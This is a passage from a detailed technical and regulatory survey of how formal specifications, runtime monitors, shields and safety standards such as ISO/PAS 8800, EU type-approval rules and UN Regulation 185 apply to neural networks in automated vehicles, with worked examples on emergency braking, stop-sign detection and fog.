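Esen and Liao include a requirement for the emergency brake that translates easily into temporal logic. With invented limits of 5 metres, 2 seconds and 0.2 seconds, it becomes:

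*always ((pedestrian detected within 5 m and time to collision < 2 s) → within 0.2 s, braking ≥ 7 m/s²)*

Suppose the car is driving at 2.8 m/s and the monitor receives new data every tenth of a second:

| Time | Distance to pedestrian | Braking | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 5.2 m | 0 m/s² | nothing to check |
| 0.1 s | 4.9 m | 0 m/s² | starts a clock that runs out at 0.3 s |
| 0.2 s | 4.6 m | 4 m/s² | keeps waiting |
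| 0.3 s | 4.4 m | 6.5 m/s² | reports a violation |

RTAMT, one of the monitors in FOCETA's parking system, also does quantitative monitoring, which measures how far a signal is from meeting a rule (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025). In the example, the braking part of the rule scores 6.5 − 7 = −0.5, meaning the brake fell short by 0.5 m/s². Two of RTAMT's three developers work for Toyota's research organisation in North America, so at least one carmaker is interested in the method.

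Scores like this can also help engineers find dangerous situations. FOCETA's program for generating tests, OpenSBT, runs a scenario in the simulator and scores it, for instance by how close the car came to a pedestrian. It then changes the scenario to get a worse result, and repeats this until it finds a failure.

The monitor in the example reports nothing if the network misses the pedestrian, which is the same gap as in the emergency braking proof. In a simulator, engineers can replace "pedestrian detected" with "pedestrian present" because the simulator tracks everyone's position. That information is not available on the road, so a rule that reliably catches the error in simulation may miss it in a real car.

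FOCETA researchers tried to reduce this problem with another monitor, FuzzOD, which compares the detected objects with separate estimates of depth and motion in the camera images. When they placed an unfamiliar object such as an animal in the simulated garage, the detector usually failed to recognise it. FuzzOD detected the inconsistency and raised its risk estimate, which made the car stop. Engineers could then add animals to the training images. FuzzOD has no formal definition of an animal or a pedestrian, and its depth and motion estimates can be wrong.

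Writing the rule correctly is also difficult. *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation* gives a sample rule for DejaVu, another monitor in the parking system. It requires the distance to every detected object to be at most the safe distance, *R*. Taken literally, the rule would make even a correctly working monitor report distant objects and accept close ones.

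### How a shield overrides a controller

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis based partly on work for FOCETA, describes a shield for the parking system's learned controller. Unlike a monitor, which detects problems, a shield changes what the car does. The controller had learned to follow a planned path, and the shield was meant to keep it from hitting pedestrians.

A shield of this kind uses a simplified model of how the car and the pedestrians move. Suppose the model gives a pedestrian beside the lane a 10% chance of stepping out in the next half second. If the car keeps its speed and the pedestrian steps out, the chance of a collision is 60%, even if the car then brakes as hard as it can. If the car slows down now, that chance falls to 5%. The risks are then:

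*keep speed: 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%*

*slow down: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%*

With a limit of 1%, the shield blocks the first action and allows the second. If the controller chooses to keep the car's speed constant, the shield slows the car instead. The controller can be as complicated as its developers like, because the calculation depends only on the actions available to the car.

These figures are invented, but they show why the thesis says that a probabilistic shield does not provide complete safety. A stricter shield would block every action that could lead to a collision, and might bring the car to an emergency stop whenever someone stood near the lane. The probabilistic version allows a small risk to make driving smoother. Its guarantee also depends on the estimated chance that the pedestrian will step out. If the true chance is 30% instead of 10%, the collision risk when slowing down is 1.5%,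 above the limit.

### From the project to the committee

FOCETA's final report says the project contributed its parking example to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's guidance on AI in cars. This is the project's most direct claim to have influenced a car standard. The report does not identify any text that resulted from the contribution, or anyone who worked on both the project and the standard.

The contribution could have been anything from a presentation to a proposed example, and a committee can discuss an example without adopting the methods behind it. In 2023, Esen and Liao still listed the draft of ISO/PAS 8800 among the standards whose relation to their platform they wanted to study. They had derived the parking system's safety requirements with SOTIF in mind. For this system, the influence of standards on research is therefore easier to trace than the reverse.

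FOCETA also connected its tools to the Evidential Tool Bus, a framework for building assurance cases, which are safety cases that can also cover other properties such as security. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) continues this work for automated driving. The aim is to keep the evidence current when engineers retrain a network, so that they do not have to rebuild the whole argument by hand.

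Even so, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) criticises an earlier safety case for the parking system for not measuring how much confidence its claims deserved. Collecting evidence automatically does not determine how much evidence is enough, and that question was also the main difficulty with SOTIF and UL 4600.

### CertiCar, SAFEXPLAIN and KI Absicherung

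CertiCar, Horizon Europe project 101138463, again promised formal guarantees. It aimed to generate collision avoidance software directly from formal rules about safety, comfort and traffic law, so that the software would be correct from the start. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* covers February 2024 to July 2025 and describes the results as those at the end of the project.

The method, symbolic control, divides the possible situations into small cells. For a car following another, one cell might cover gaps between 20 and 21 metres and speed differences between 2 and 3 m/s. For each cell and each command, such as "brake gently", a program calculates every cell the car might enter next. It marks the cells that contain a collision as unsafe. It then marks any cell in which every command might lead to an unsafe cell, and repeats this step until it finds no more. In the remaining cells,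 the controller may use only commands certain to keep the car out of unsafe cells.

The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of quantities. Two quantities with 100 steps each give 10,000 cells, and five give 10 billion. This is why CertiCar also worked on faster computation.

By July 2025, CertiCar had generated controllers and run them in a simulator, in situations including overtaking, merging and emergency braking. It had also worked out how to run them on a computer designed for vehicles, but left track tests for a later phase. The controllers received a map of occupied spaces from the simulator, so their guarantees, like those of Pek's software, do not cover perception. The project expected its approach to reduce the necessary test distance by orders of magnitude, but a simulator study cannot establish that.

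Other publicly funded projects concentrated on perception and promised less. SAFEXPLAIN, a Horizon Europe project led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, worked on making deep learning explainable and traceable enough for safety engineering, with examples from cars, trains and spacecraft. In the nationally funded German project KI Absicherung, carmakers, suppliers and researchers set out to develop a safety argument for networks that detect pedestrians and to find measurements and tests to support it. FOCETA began with more ambitious verification plans but ended up with a similar combination of tests and argument.

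### Did the projects retreat from proof?

FOCETA set out to adapt verification to learned components, but it retreated from that goal for perception. Its parking system relied on tests, monitors and a shield to deal with the detector's mistakes. The final report and Esen and Liao both use "verify" for methods that measure performance on examples, which partly hides the retreat. Researchers who report to their funder have an obvious reason to describe their results in the language of the original promise.

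The evidence on motion planning is more favourable. Pek's software still uses a proof, but calculates it for one situation at a time and leaves the learned planner unverified. CertiCar's controllers also rely on a proof. Both projects applied the formal guarantee to a task that engineers can describe with positions, speeds and distances.

FOCETA also used formal specifications for more than proofs. Engineers can use the same braking rule to clarify a requirement, judge a simulated test and monitor the car. These uses don't require a complete specification. A braking rule can reveal a real fault even if nobody has defined a pedestrian in pixels, although a proof of the whole car would need that definition.

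The usefulness of this work to carmakers is less certain. FOCETA and CertiCar reported driving results only from simulation, and Pek's software did not control a car in public traffic. Bosch's use of reachable sets for testing was closer to ordinary engineering, but was still part of a research project.

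## ISO/PAS 8800 writes rules for neural components, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its first car safety document written for AI. FOCETA reported contributing its parking example to it. The document gives carmakers a method for handling neural networks whose tasks have no complete specification. They write measurable requirements, collect data to match them, test the network and argue that the result is safe enough.

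The project began on 10 September 2021 in a new working group on safety and artificial intelligence, according to DIN. UL Solutions, which sells training and advice on the document, reports in its post *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* that experts from 17 countries took part.

### How it extends ISO 26262 and SOTIF

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and SOTIF covers functional insufficiencies. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the text of ISO/PAS 8800, keeps this division and adapts both standards to AI. It adjusts clauses of ISO 26262 and extends SOTIF with a model of how errors in an AI system arise.

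In UL Solutions' example of such a chain of causes, the engineers' specification omits a kind of animal, so the training images don't include it. When the animal appears on the road (the triggering condition), the network fails to detect it and the car may hit it. Engineers who trace the error back can correct the specification and add images of the animal.

Both ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 can apply within one AI system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a 2025 case study of a network that estimates a battery's charge, explains that the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while the conventional program that prepares its inputs stays under ISO 26262. SOTIF does not always apply, because it covers functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. For example, ISO says that an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance falls outside SOTIF but within ISO/PAS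 8800.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Before a network's developers can apply the document, those engineers have to decide how often the network may fail. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that no such limits exist for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over, which would mean that ISO/PAS 8800 starts after one of the hardest steps.

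### What developers have to do

ISO says it is "not possible" to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. Koopman defended UL 4600 on much the same grounds. ISO/PAS 8800 instead focuses on principles for an assurance argument, a safety case for the AI parts of a particular vehicle. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that developers work on this argument throughout the system's life.

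The document does contain binding requirements, many of which Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates. Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York and sits on the British committee that follows the ISO work. The main requirements are:

| Stage | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements | trace each one to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure; report any inputs for which the system does not meet them |
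| Design | justify the choice of AI technology; assess differences between the development computer and the one in the car |
| Data | look for gaps in each dataset that could violate a safety requirement; trace dataset requirements to safety requirements |
| Verification | test the whole AI system and every component that can be tested alone, with pass/fail criteria for each component test |
| Validation | confirm that the AI system meets its safety requirements as part of the larger system |

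One objective of ISO/PAS 8800 is a "complete and consistent" set of safety requirements. ISO means a set sufficient to ensure safety, not the complete specification that a proof needs. Requirements can be error rates, so developers don't have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

The most distinctive rules in ISO/PAS 8800 concern data. Under SOTIF, labelled images already served in place of the missing specification. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to specify the images themselves. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how reviewers then check that each dataset requirement is unambiguous, feasible and verifiable, as they would for ordinary software.

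### The place of formal methods

No heading in ISO/PAS 8800 mentions formal methods. The headings in the verification and validation clause cover component testing, testing methods, and the choice between virtual and physical tests. The requirements that Hawkins restates mandate testing but not proof.

Developers must derive component tests with an appropriate combination of methods from ISO 26262. One method divides the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and tests examples from each. This suits the braking program because engineers can see from its code which inputs it treats alike. Engineers can also define a class such as "stop signs in light rain" for a neural network, but the network may not treat all the images in it alike, so success on one doesn't guarantee success on the next.

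Verification has to provide evidence that the system meets its requirements, and a developer may still offer a proof as such evidence. But ISO/PAS 8800 does little to encourage this. Its introduction names the first part of the ISO/IEC series on the robustness of neural networks as an example of further guidance, but not the second part, on formal methods, which came out 16 months before ISO/PAS 8800. The second part describes formal methods as complementary to other methods such as statistical tests.

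Researchers have proposed roles for formal specifications within the new framework. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) turns the specifications into runtime monitors that keep a network's output within stated limits, and links these monitors to the ISO/PAS 8800 clauses on operation. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) treats proofs about networks as strong evidence for specific properties, but argues that the proofs need a formal framework connecting each requirement to a measurement and a result. Neither paper shows that carmakers work this way.

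One annex of ISO/PAS 8800 examines where ISO 26262 does not fit machine learning, as Salay and colleagues had done in 2017. Another discusses which parts of a network count as software units, a question participants in the Swedish workshops had wanted answered.

### A stop sign within 80 metres

Hawkins works through an example, published by the British standards body BSI, of a network that has to find stop signs in camera images. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example to explain York's own method for building safety cases.

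The vehicle's safety engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. From this they derive three requirements for the network:

1. It must detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
2. If there is no stop sign, the chance that it reports one must be below 1% in each frame.
3. It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

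Other parts of the car have to make up for the errors these rates allow. At ten frames a second, the camera takes 36,000 frames in an hour without stop signs, so the second requirement permits almost 360 false detections. The decision software could wait for three detections in a row before reacting. If errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one every 28 hours, but it would also delay the response to real signs.

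The next step translates the three requirements into mean average precision, a measure that developers of such networks normally use. A detector gives each detection a confidence score, and engineers choose the minimum score for a detection to count. Lowering this threshold finds more signs but usually adds false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off as a number from 0 to 1. A detection is treated as correct only if its box overlaps the true box well enough. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision values for several kinds of object. Hawkins requires at least 0.90 for stop signs.

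Meeting this figure does not guarantee the original 95%. A detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. It would pass the new requirement while missing twice as many frames as the first requirement allows. But Hawkins says that developers must justify the threshold against all three requirements, so a careful assessor should catch this.

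### Ambiguities that a formula would expose

The requirements contain numbers, but they are not yet a formal specification. Hawkins words the second requirement as a ban on detecting an absent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame", which, read literally, would allow a false detection in 98% of frames. Paterson and colleagues clearly state the limit as less than 1%, the version given above.

The first requirement also has two possible meanings. It may refer to all frames taken together:

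*detected frames for all signs / frames containing all signs ≥ 0.95*

Or it may apply to each sign separately:

*for every sign s: detected frames of s / frames containing s ≥ 0.95*

If a car takes 20 frames while approaching each sign, the second version requires at least 19 detections for every sign. The first allows the network to miss some signs completely. An average over a test set corresponds more closely to the first version, so the difference matters for safety:

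| How the errors occur | Frames missed | Signs missed in all 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| independently in each frame | 5% | about 1 in 10²⁶ |
| 4% of signs are never detected, and about 1% of frames are missed for the others | 5% | 4% |
| each sign is detected in every frame or in none | 5% | 5% |

The first row comes from raising 0.05 to the 20th power. If errors were independent, a total miss would never happen in practice. But a sign that is hidden by a branch, covered in stickers or obscured by fog usually looks much the same throughout the approach. In the worst case, a car that meets 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles would miss five of them. Engineers therefore can't infer much about missed signs from a per-frame error rate until they have measured how errors cluster. Maps or other sensors may help, but only if they don't fail at the same time.

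The check on position also contains a logical slip. To link the overlap of boxes to the 1.2 metres, Hawkins proposes showing that any box that overlaps too little is also too far from the true position. This would show only that the overlap rule is not too strict. Safety depends on the converse, that every box too far from the true position also fails the overlap rule.

Writing the requirements as formulas would be enough to reveal these problems, as it was with the traffic rule for red lights.

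### From conditions to images

The network must also reach 0.90 in bad conditions. Hawkins gives a simplified list:

- four levels of rain
- four levels of fog
- four settings for glare
- three levels of light
- three degrees to which something hides the sign
- three degrees of damage to the sign

The dataset has to include every viable combination. There are 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3), although some, such as strong glare in darkness, may not occur. The example's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. If every combination were viable for every type, there would be 74,304 cases, more than the number of images.

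Other data requirements concern the camera, the labels and the balance between types of sign. The requirements call for British road signs, but the images come from German roads. The developers remove the irrelevant signs, although this cannot supply British signs missing from the German collection. The collection also has too few images of heavy rain, so the developers create synthetic ones. They use simple formulas to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, then inspect random samples of the AI-generated images.

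The developers train many versions of a YOLO network, starting from one used in an autonomous lorry. They keep those that pass an internal test and choose the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false alarms. Different people then assemble a separate verification dataset with more extreme cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. This independence matters because developers who repeatedly adjust a network to pass a test can overfit it to that test.

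### What the haze result covers

Fog is especially difficult for the example's camera, so Hawkins uses DeepCert, which represents haze by blending each pixel with a single colour. The selected network keeps a mean average precision of at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, where half of each pixel's value comes from the haze. Hawkins says DeepCert provides both test and formal verification evidence.

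According to Paterson and colleagues, the formal proof shows that haze below the stated level will not change the network's classification of any sample in the verification set. It does not cover other photographs of stop signs. It also concerns only labels, while mean average precision depends on whether the network finds the sign and draws the box correctly, which Paterson and colleagues would verify with a different method. DeepCert's proofs therefore cannot establish the 0.90 figure without further evidence, such as tests.

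They also call their version of the graph "illustrative" and warn that current proof techniques do not scale to many industrial networks. The example shows how a developer could use a proof within ISO/PAS 8800, but it is weak evidence that anyone has proved such a result for a production network. Hawkins describes using DeepCert for the listed conditions but shows a result only for haze.

Somebody must also relate a haze level of 0.5 to real fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which fog reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. Assuming that a sign's contrast fades at the same rate, the haze levels would be:

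| Visibility | Haze level for a sign 80 m away | Distance at which haze falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.21 | 231 m |
| 350 m | 0.50 | 81 m |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 46 m |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 23 m |

On this estimate, the result covers the full 80 metres only when visibility is about 350 metres or more. At a visibility of 100 metres, it would cover only the last 23 metres, which is less than the 32 metres a car travelling at 50 km/h needs to stop with gentle braking of 3 m/s². The vehicle's engineers could make the car slow down in fog or exclude thick fog from its operational design domain. Hawkins suggests a limit of this kind as one possible outcome of verification.

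Paterson and colleagues provide a template for using a proof in a safety case. Developers have to show that the proof succeeded, that the formal model represents the network and its surroundings well enough, and that the proved property captures what the safety requirement was meant to achieve. Calculation can settle only the first, so people have to judge the other two, as they did with the assumptions behind the braking program.

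The network in the car may also differ from the one the developers verified. In the example, the car's computer stores the weights at lower precision to save space, which can change some of the network's outputs. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification activities on the car's hardware. A proof about the original weights would not automatically apply to the rounded ones.

### Networks that drive from camera to steering

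The stop-sign method requires a component whose output engineers can compare with labelled images. An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands, and may never report a stop sign. Salay and colleagues advised against such networks in 2017.

ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to particular AI methods, so it does not exclude a single network that does all the driving. But its requirements assume that developers allocate safety requirements to components, test components separately where possible, and then combine them. With such a network, the component's requirement becomes the requirement for nearly the whole car. Engineers can test whether the car stops for signs, but can no longer measure how many signs the network detects.

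This makes testing harder. Suppose a car is allowed to fail to stop at no more than one stop sign in 10,000. By the statistical rule used for SOTIF, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Engineers can reuse recorded images to test a detector, but recordings are less useful for a network that steers, because each steering command changes what the camera sees next. They need a simulator or a real car to test that network, and they may have to repeat many of the tests after retraining it.

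The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) concludes that formal safety proofs cannot be expected for such complex systems at present. Developers often train a large pretrained network further for driving, which makes earlier proofs or tests of that network obsolete. Ullrich and colleagues doubt that a general formal solution is even a sensible goal when people use AI for a task because the task is too complex to write down.

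They propose checking the assumptions hidden in the data instead. Engineers would train and test the network in simulation, move gradually to real roads, and monitor whether the car encounters situations unlike its training data. If an assumption fails, they would restrict where the car may drive or change the network. This is a reasonable answer to the lack of a complete specification, but like the Swedish safety cage, it cannot help when a network fails in a familiar situation.

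The objection to a general proof is also weaker against partial rules. An end-to-end network may output a path as positions and speeds, the quantities used in RSS and in Pek's fallback manoeuvres. A monitor like those in *Taming Silent Failures* could check each path against such a rule without examining the network, but it would need its own information about other vehicles, pedestrians and signs. If a second neural detector supplied that information, engineers would have to assess the detector much as Hawkins assesses the stop-sign network. The component-level rules would then apply to the monitor instead of the driving network.

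Some developers also want to use large language models in cars. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines two of the problems: whether the model's behaviour reflects human values, and whether it answers in time. It finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on values, and that its solutions and those in SOTIF are incomplete for language models. It also notes that some problems arise with the model's supplier, which changes what safety engineers need from the supplier.

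The paper's example of a safety argument concerns steering that comes too late, and it relies on two specific controls. The timing requirement is easy to specify because engineers can write a deadline as a formula and use a monitor to check it, as with the braking program. It is much harder to define what makes a steering command good.

### Related documents on AI and automated driving

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, covers AI in safety functions generally. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can find other methods that provide the necessary properties. For Class III, engineers cannot find such methods. A separate scale, the usage level, describes the role AI plays in the system.

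The report explains why some models fit the existing standards. If science already describes how the inputs determine the output, developers can build a transparent and sufficiently complete model and show that it meets the requirements. This is hard without such a description. Spanfelner and colleagues had made the same distinction in 2012, contrasting antilock brakes with recognition tasks. The report lists the "non-existence of an a priori specification" among the problems for verification.

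For technology that cannot meet the existing standards directly, ISO/IEC proposes that developers set acceptance criteria for three stages: acquiring the data, learning from it and producing the outputs. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts parts of this framework to cars but does not use the classes explicitly. It notes, however, that ISO 26262 alone is enough for some AI technology, which corresponds to Class I.

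A Technical Specification, TS 22440, is to follow the report. BSI's reason for it is that the general safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. BSI also says that a joint working group brings together the AI and functional safety committees.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) dates ISO/TS 5083 to 2025. The specification covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. ISO/PAS 8800 does not include hazard analysis, and ISO lists TS 5083 among the documents engineers can use for it.

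### From a temporary document to a full standard

ISO planned a second part of ISO/PAS 8800, on general requirements, but the project never got past the preliminary stage. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026) lists it at stage 00.98 ("Proposal for new project abandoned") as of 16 March 2026.

ISO was still working on the subject. On 3 March, ISO (2026) had received a proposal for an ISO 8800-2, without "PAS" in the name. On 7 October it registered two projects for full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for all kinds of AI and describe the safety lifecycle. Later parts will set more detailed requirements for methods such as machine learning.

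The schedule is tight because ISO/PAS 8800 can remain in force only until December 2030. If the new parts take three years, they will be ready in October 2029, but the later parts on machine learning may not be. Neither scope mentions formal methods.

Two Technical Reports are also under way, both started on 2 June 2026 according to DIN. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* will provide examples, and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* will cover ways to measure safety. The second could help assessors decide whether a threshold such as 0.90 is good enough. A Technical Report cannot require a threshold, so developers will still have to choose and defend one unless the new standard or a contract sets it.

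## What vehicle law asks of AI, 2019 to 2026

ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, but carmakers need type approval to sell a driverless vehicle in the European Union. The EU's 2022 approval rules rely on audits, documents, tests and reports on vehicles in use. They do not require a formal specification of a neural component or a proof about one. The newer UN rules call for much the same evidence.

### The EU's approval rules

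The General Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, sets safety requirements for new vehicles. Article 11 lists the systems that automated vehicles need and empowers the European Commission to write the technical details. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles used for driving within a set area, driving along a set route, or valet parking. Automated lane keeping on motorways falls under UN Regulation 157 instead.

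The manufacturer and the approval authority share the work as follows:

| Evidence | What the manufacturer does | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | runs documented processes for development, operation and updates | audits them and grants a certificate for up to three years |
| Documentation | explains the design and argues that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk | spot-checks the argument and whether the design matches it |
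| Tests | declares the limits within which the vehicle can drive | chooses test parameters, and conducts or witnesses tests |
| Reports from the road | reports serious collisions without delay, certain other problems within a month, and overall performance every year | shares the yearly reports with other authorities |

The manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety after approval.

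Manufacturers also set their own acceptance criteria. A footnote suggests at most one death in 10 million hours of operation. This is the rate from the SOTIF example, and demonstrating it would take about 30 million hours. Waymo's 100 million driverless miles amount to only about 4 million hours at 25 miles per hour. A manufacturer may therefore use another measure if it can justify the choice. It must also show that the vehicle is no more dangerous than one with a human driver in each safety-relevant scenario, so good results on quiet roads cannot make up for poor ones at pedestrian crossings.

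### One clause on learning

Only one sentence in the 2022 rules mentions learning, and it requires the manufacturer to "document the data processing if continuous learning algorithms are implemented". Engineers train most networks in cars before sale and then fix the weights, so the requirement does not apply to those networks. The rules set no requirements for training images or labels, the main subject of the distinctive requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. The rules also set no limit on how often a network may miss a pedestrian.

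Some general clauses affect neural components. One requires the manufacturer to list all input variables and describe how each affects the vehicle's behaviour. This is easy for the emergency braking program, which has one obstacle signal, but a camera image contains millions of values, and nobody can usefully describe the effect of each. The manufacturer could list "camera image" as a single input, but the authority would learn little from that.

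Another clause requires manufacturers to demonstrate "adequate robustness" of perception against faulty sensor data and bad weather. It doesn't define "adequate" or prescribe a method. A manufacturer could offer a proof about haze like the one in Hawkins's stop-sign example, or only test results.

The passage closest to formal verification covers simulation. Manufacturers who use simulation as evidence must document how they checked the simulator's code, for example by static analysis or by comparing its results with exact solutions. They must also estimate the simulator's rounding errors and keep them small. No clause requires an equivalent check of the neural network's calculations in the car.

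### Formulas for movement, dummies for perception

The Commission wrote some formal specifications into the rules itself. They include a version of Regulation 157's cut-in inequality, extended to cyclists and pedestrians. The vehicle must avoid a collision if:

*TTC > v_rel / 2β + ρ + τ/2*

Here *v_rel* is again the difference in speed, *β* is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, *ρ* is the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking, and *τ* is the time braking takes to reach full strength. This gradual build-up adds a delay of about *τ*/2.

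For an ordinary car, *β* is 6 m/s² and *τ* is 0.3 seconds. If another car cuts in 12 m/s slower, the limit is 12/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.25 seconds, or a gap of 15 metres. For a bus with standing passengers, the values are 2.4 m/s² and 0.12 seconds, because hard braking would throw people over. The limit rises to 2.66 seconds, or a gap of 31.9 metres, so the bus does not have to avoid as many collisions. Manufacturers may use other parameters if they document their assumptions, show that the vehicle is still safe, and support this with data from the road.

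For perception, the rules specify what the whole vehicle must achieve. In towns and on country roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is hidden at first, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

This requirement applies even if the network misses the pedestrian, unlike the monitor's rule in FOCETA's parking example. The authority can check it by moving a dummy across a test track, without anyone having to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

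A test dummy represents very few of the people a car will meet. Even if a car passed 300 varied pedestrian tests without a collision, and the tests were a fair sample of real crossings, they would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails at fewer than one crossing in 100.

Another test checks for false alarms. The vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

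The manufacturer has to demonstrate that the vehicle remains under safe control even in conditions that nobody tests. A proof about the vehicle's planned movements could help, because it would cover many of these conditions at once. It could not replace the physical tests, which the authority must conduct or witness.

### Cars under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. A network that serves as a safety component of a car can be high-risk. But the Act lists vehicle legislation in Section B of Annex I, and most of these duties do not apply directly to products covered by that section.

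The AI Act's duties are meant to reach cars through future vehicle rules. The European Commission's *Article 109* reproduces a paragraph that the Act adds to Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation. Under that paragraph, the requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when the Commission writes technical rules about AI safety components. *Article 107*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces a similar addition to the EU's general type-approval regulation. Under a recital quoted in the firm's *Article 104*, the Commission should respect the technical features of each sector and not interfere with existing approval systems.

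The phrase "taken into account" gives the Commission broad discretion. It must consider the AI Act's requirements for training data, for example, but it could conclude that vehicle tests already achieve what those requirements are for. Copying the Act's requirements into vehicle law would add the missing rules on data but would not make formal proofs compulsory, because the Act's provisions on accuracy and robustness do not prescribe formal methods either.

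The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, amended the Act in 2026. The proposal included later deadlines for the high-risk duties, but the delay matters little to carmakers because most of those duties do not bind them directly. A text from the Council of the European Union addresses overlaps between the Act and the product laws in Section A of Annex I, which apply alongside it. Vehicle laws are not in that section, and the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026 still contains Article 109.

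The Commission's latest amendment to the driverless vehicle rules does not appear to draw on the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adopted on 3 March 2026, adds requirements for automated valet parking, the use that FOCETA had simulated. Until then, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of a driverless type per year, and the new requirements prepare for unlimited numbers. In the recitals, the Commission calls for additional safety requirements and validation "through selected scenarios". It justifies the change by progress in technology and in UN rules on steering and braking, and does not mention the AI Act. The duty in Article 109 was probably not yet binding, since most of the Act was due to apply only from August 2026.

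### UN Regulation 185

The UN's vehicle forum voted for its rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts because its members belong to two different agreements. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the legal difference:

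- The UN Regulation, number 185, is for places with type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. It is binding once they apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals.
- The Global Technical Regulation, number 26, is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. It binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into its own law.

The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of Regulation 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the parties will adopt it at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, so it will not enter into force in 2026.

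UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system, and must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. They must also present a safety case, which, according to Inside Global Tech, must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after sale.

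In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely on these elements more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises the main parts of the draft, which include neither formal specification nor proof. A manufacturer can still use a proof as evidence in its safety case.

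Much will depend on how authorities interpret the rules. A guidance document is meant to explain what evidence authorities should expect, but the spring draft still needed restructuring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The drafting group has also asked for permission to amend both texts, with final proposals due by January 2029.

### Unfinished UN guidance on AI

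The forum also set up a working group on AI in March 2025, after a proposal from Britain and Germany. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, the two countries stated that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, and that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes". The EU's rules had by then relied on audits for more than two years.

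The group's draft of April 2026 covers networks for perception, planning and control, as well as end-to-end networks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It lists risks at five stages, from specification to monitoring in use. The draft was still unfinished two months later, and GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) records a request for an extension until June 2027, which the forum granted.

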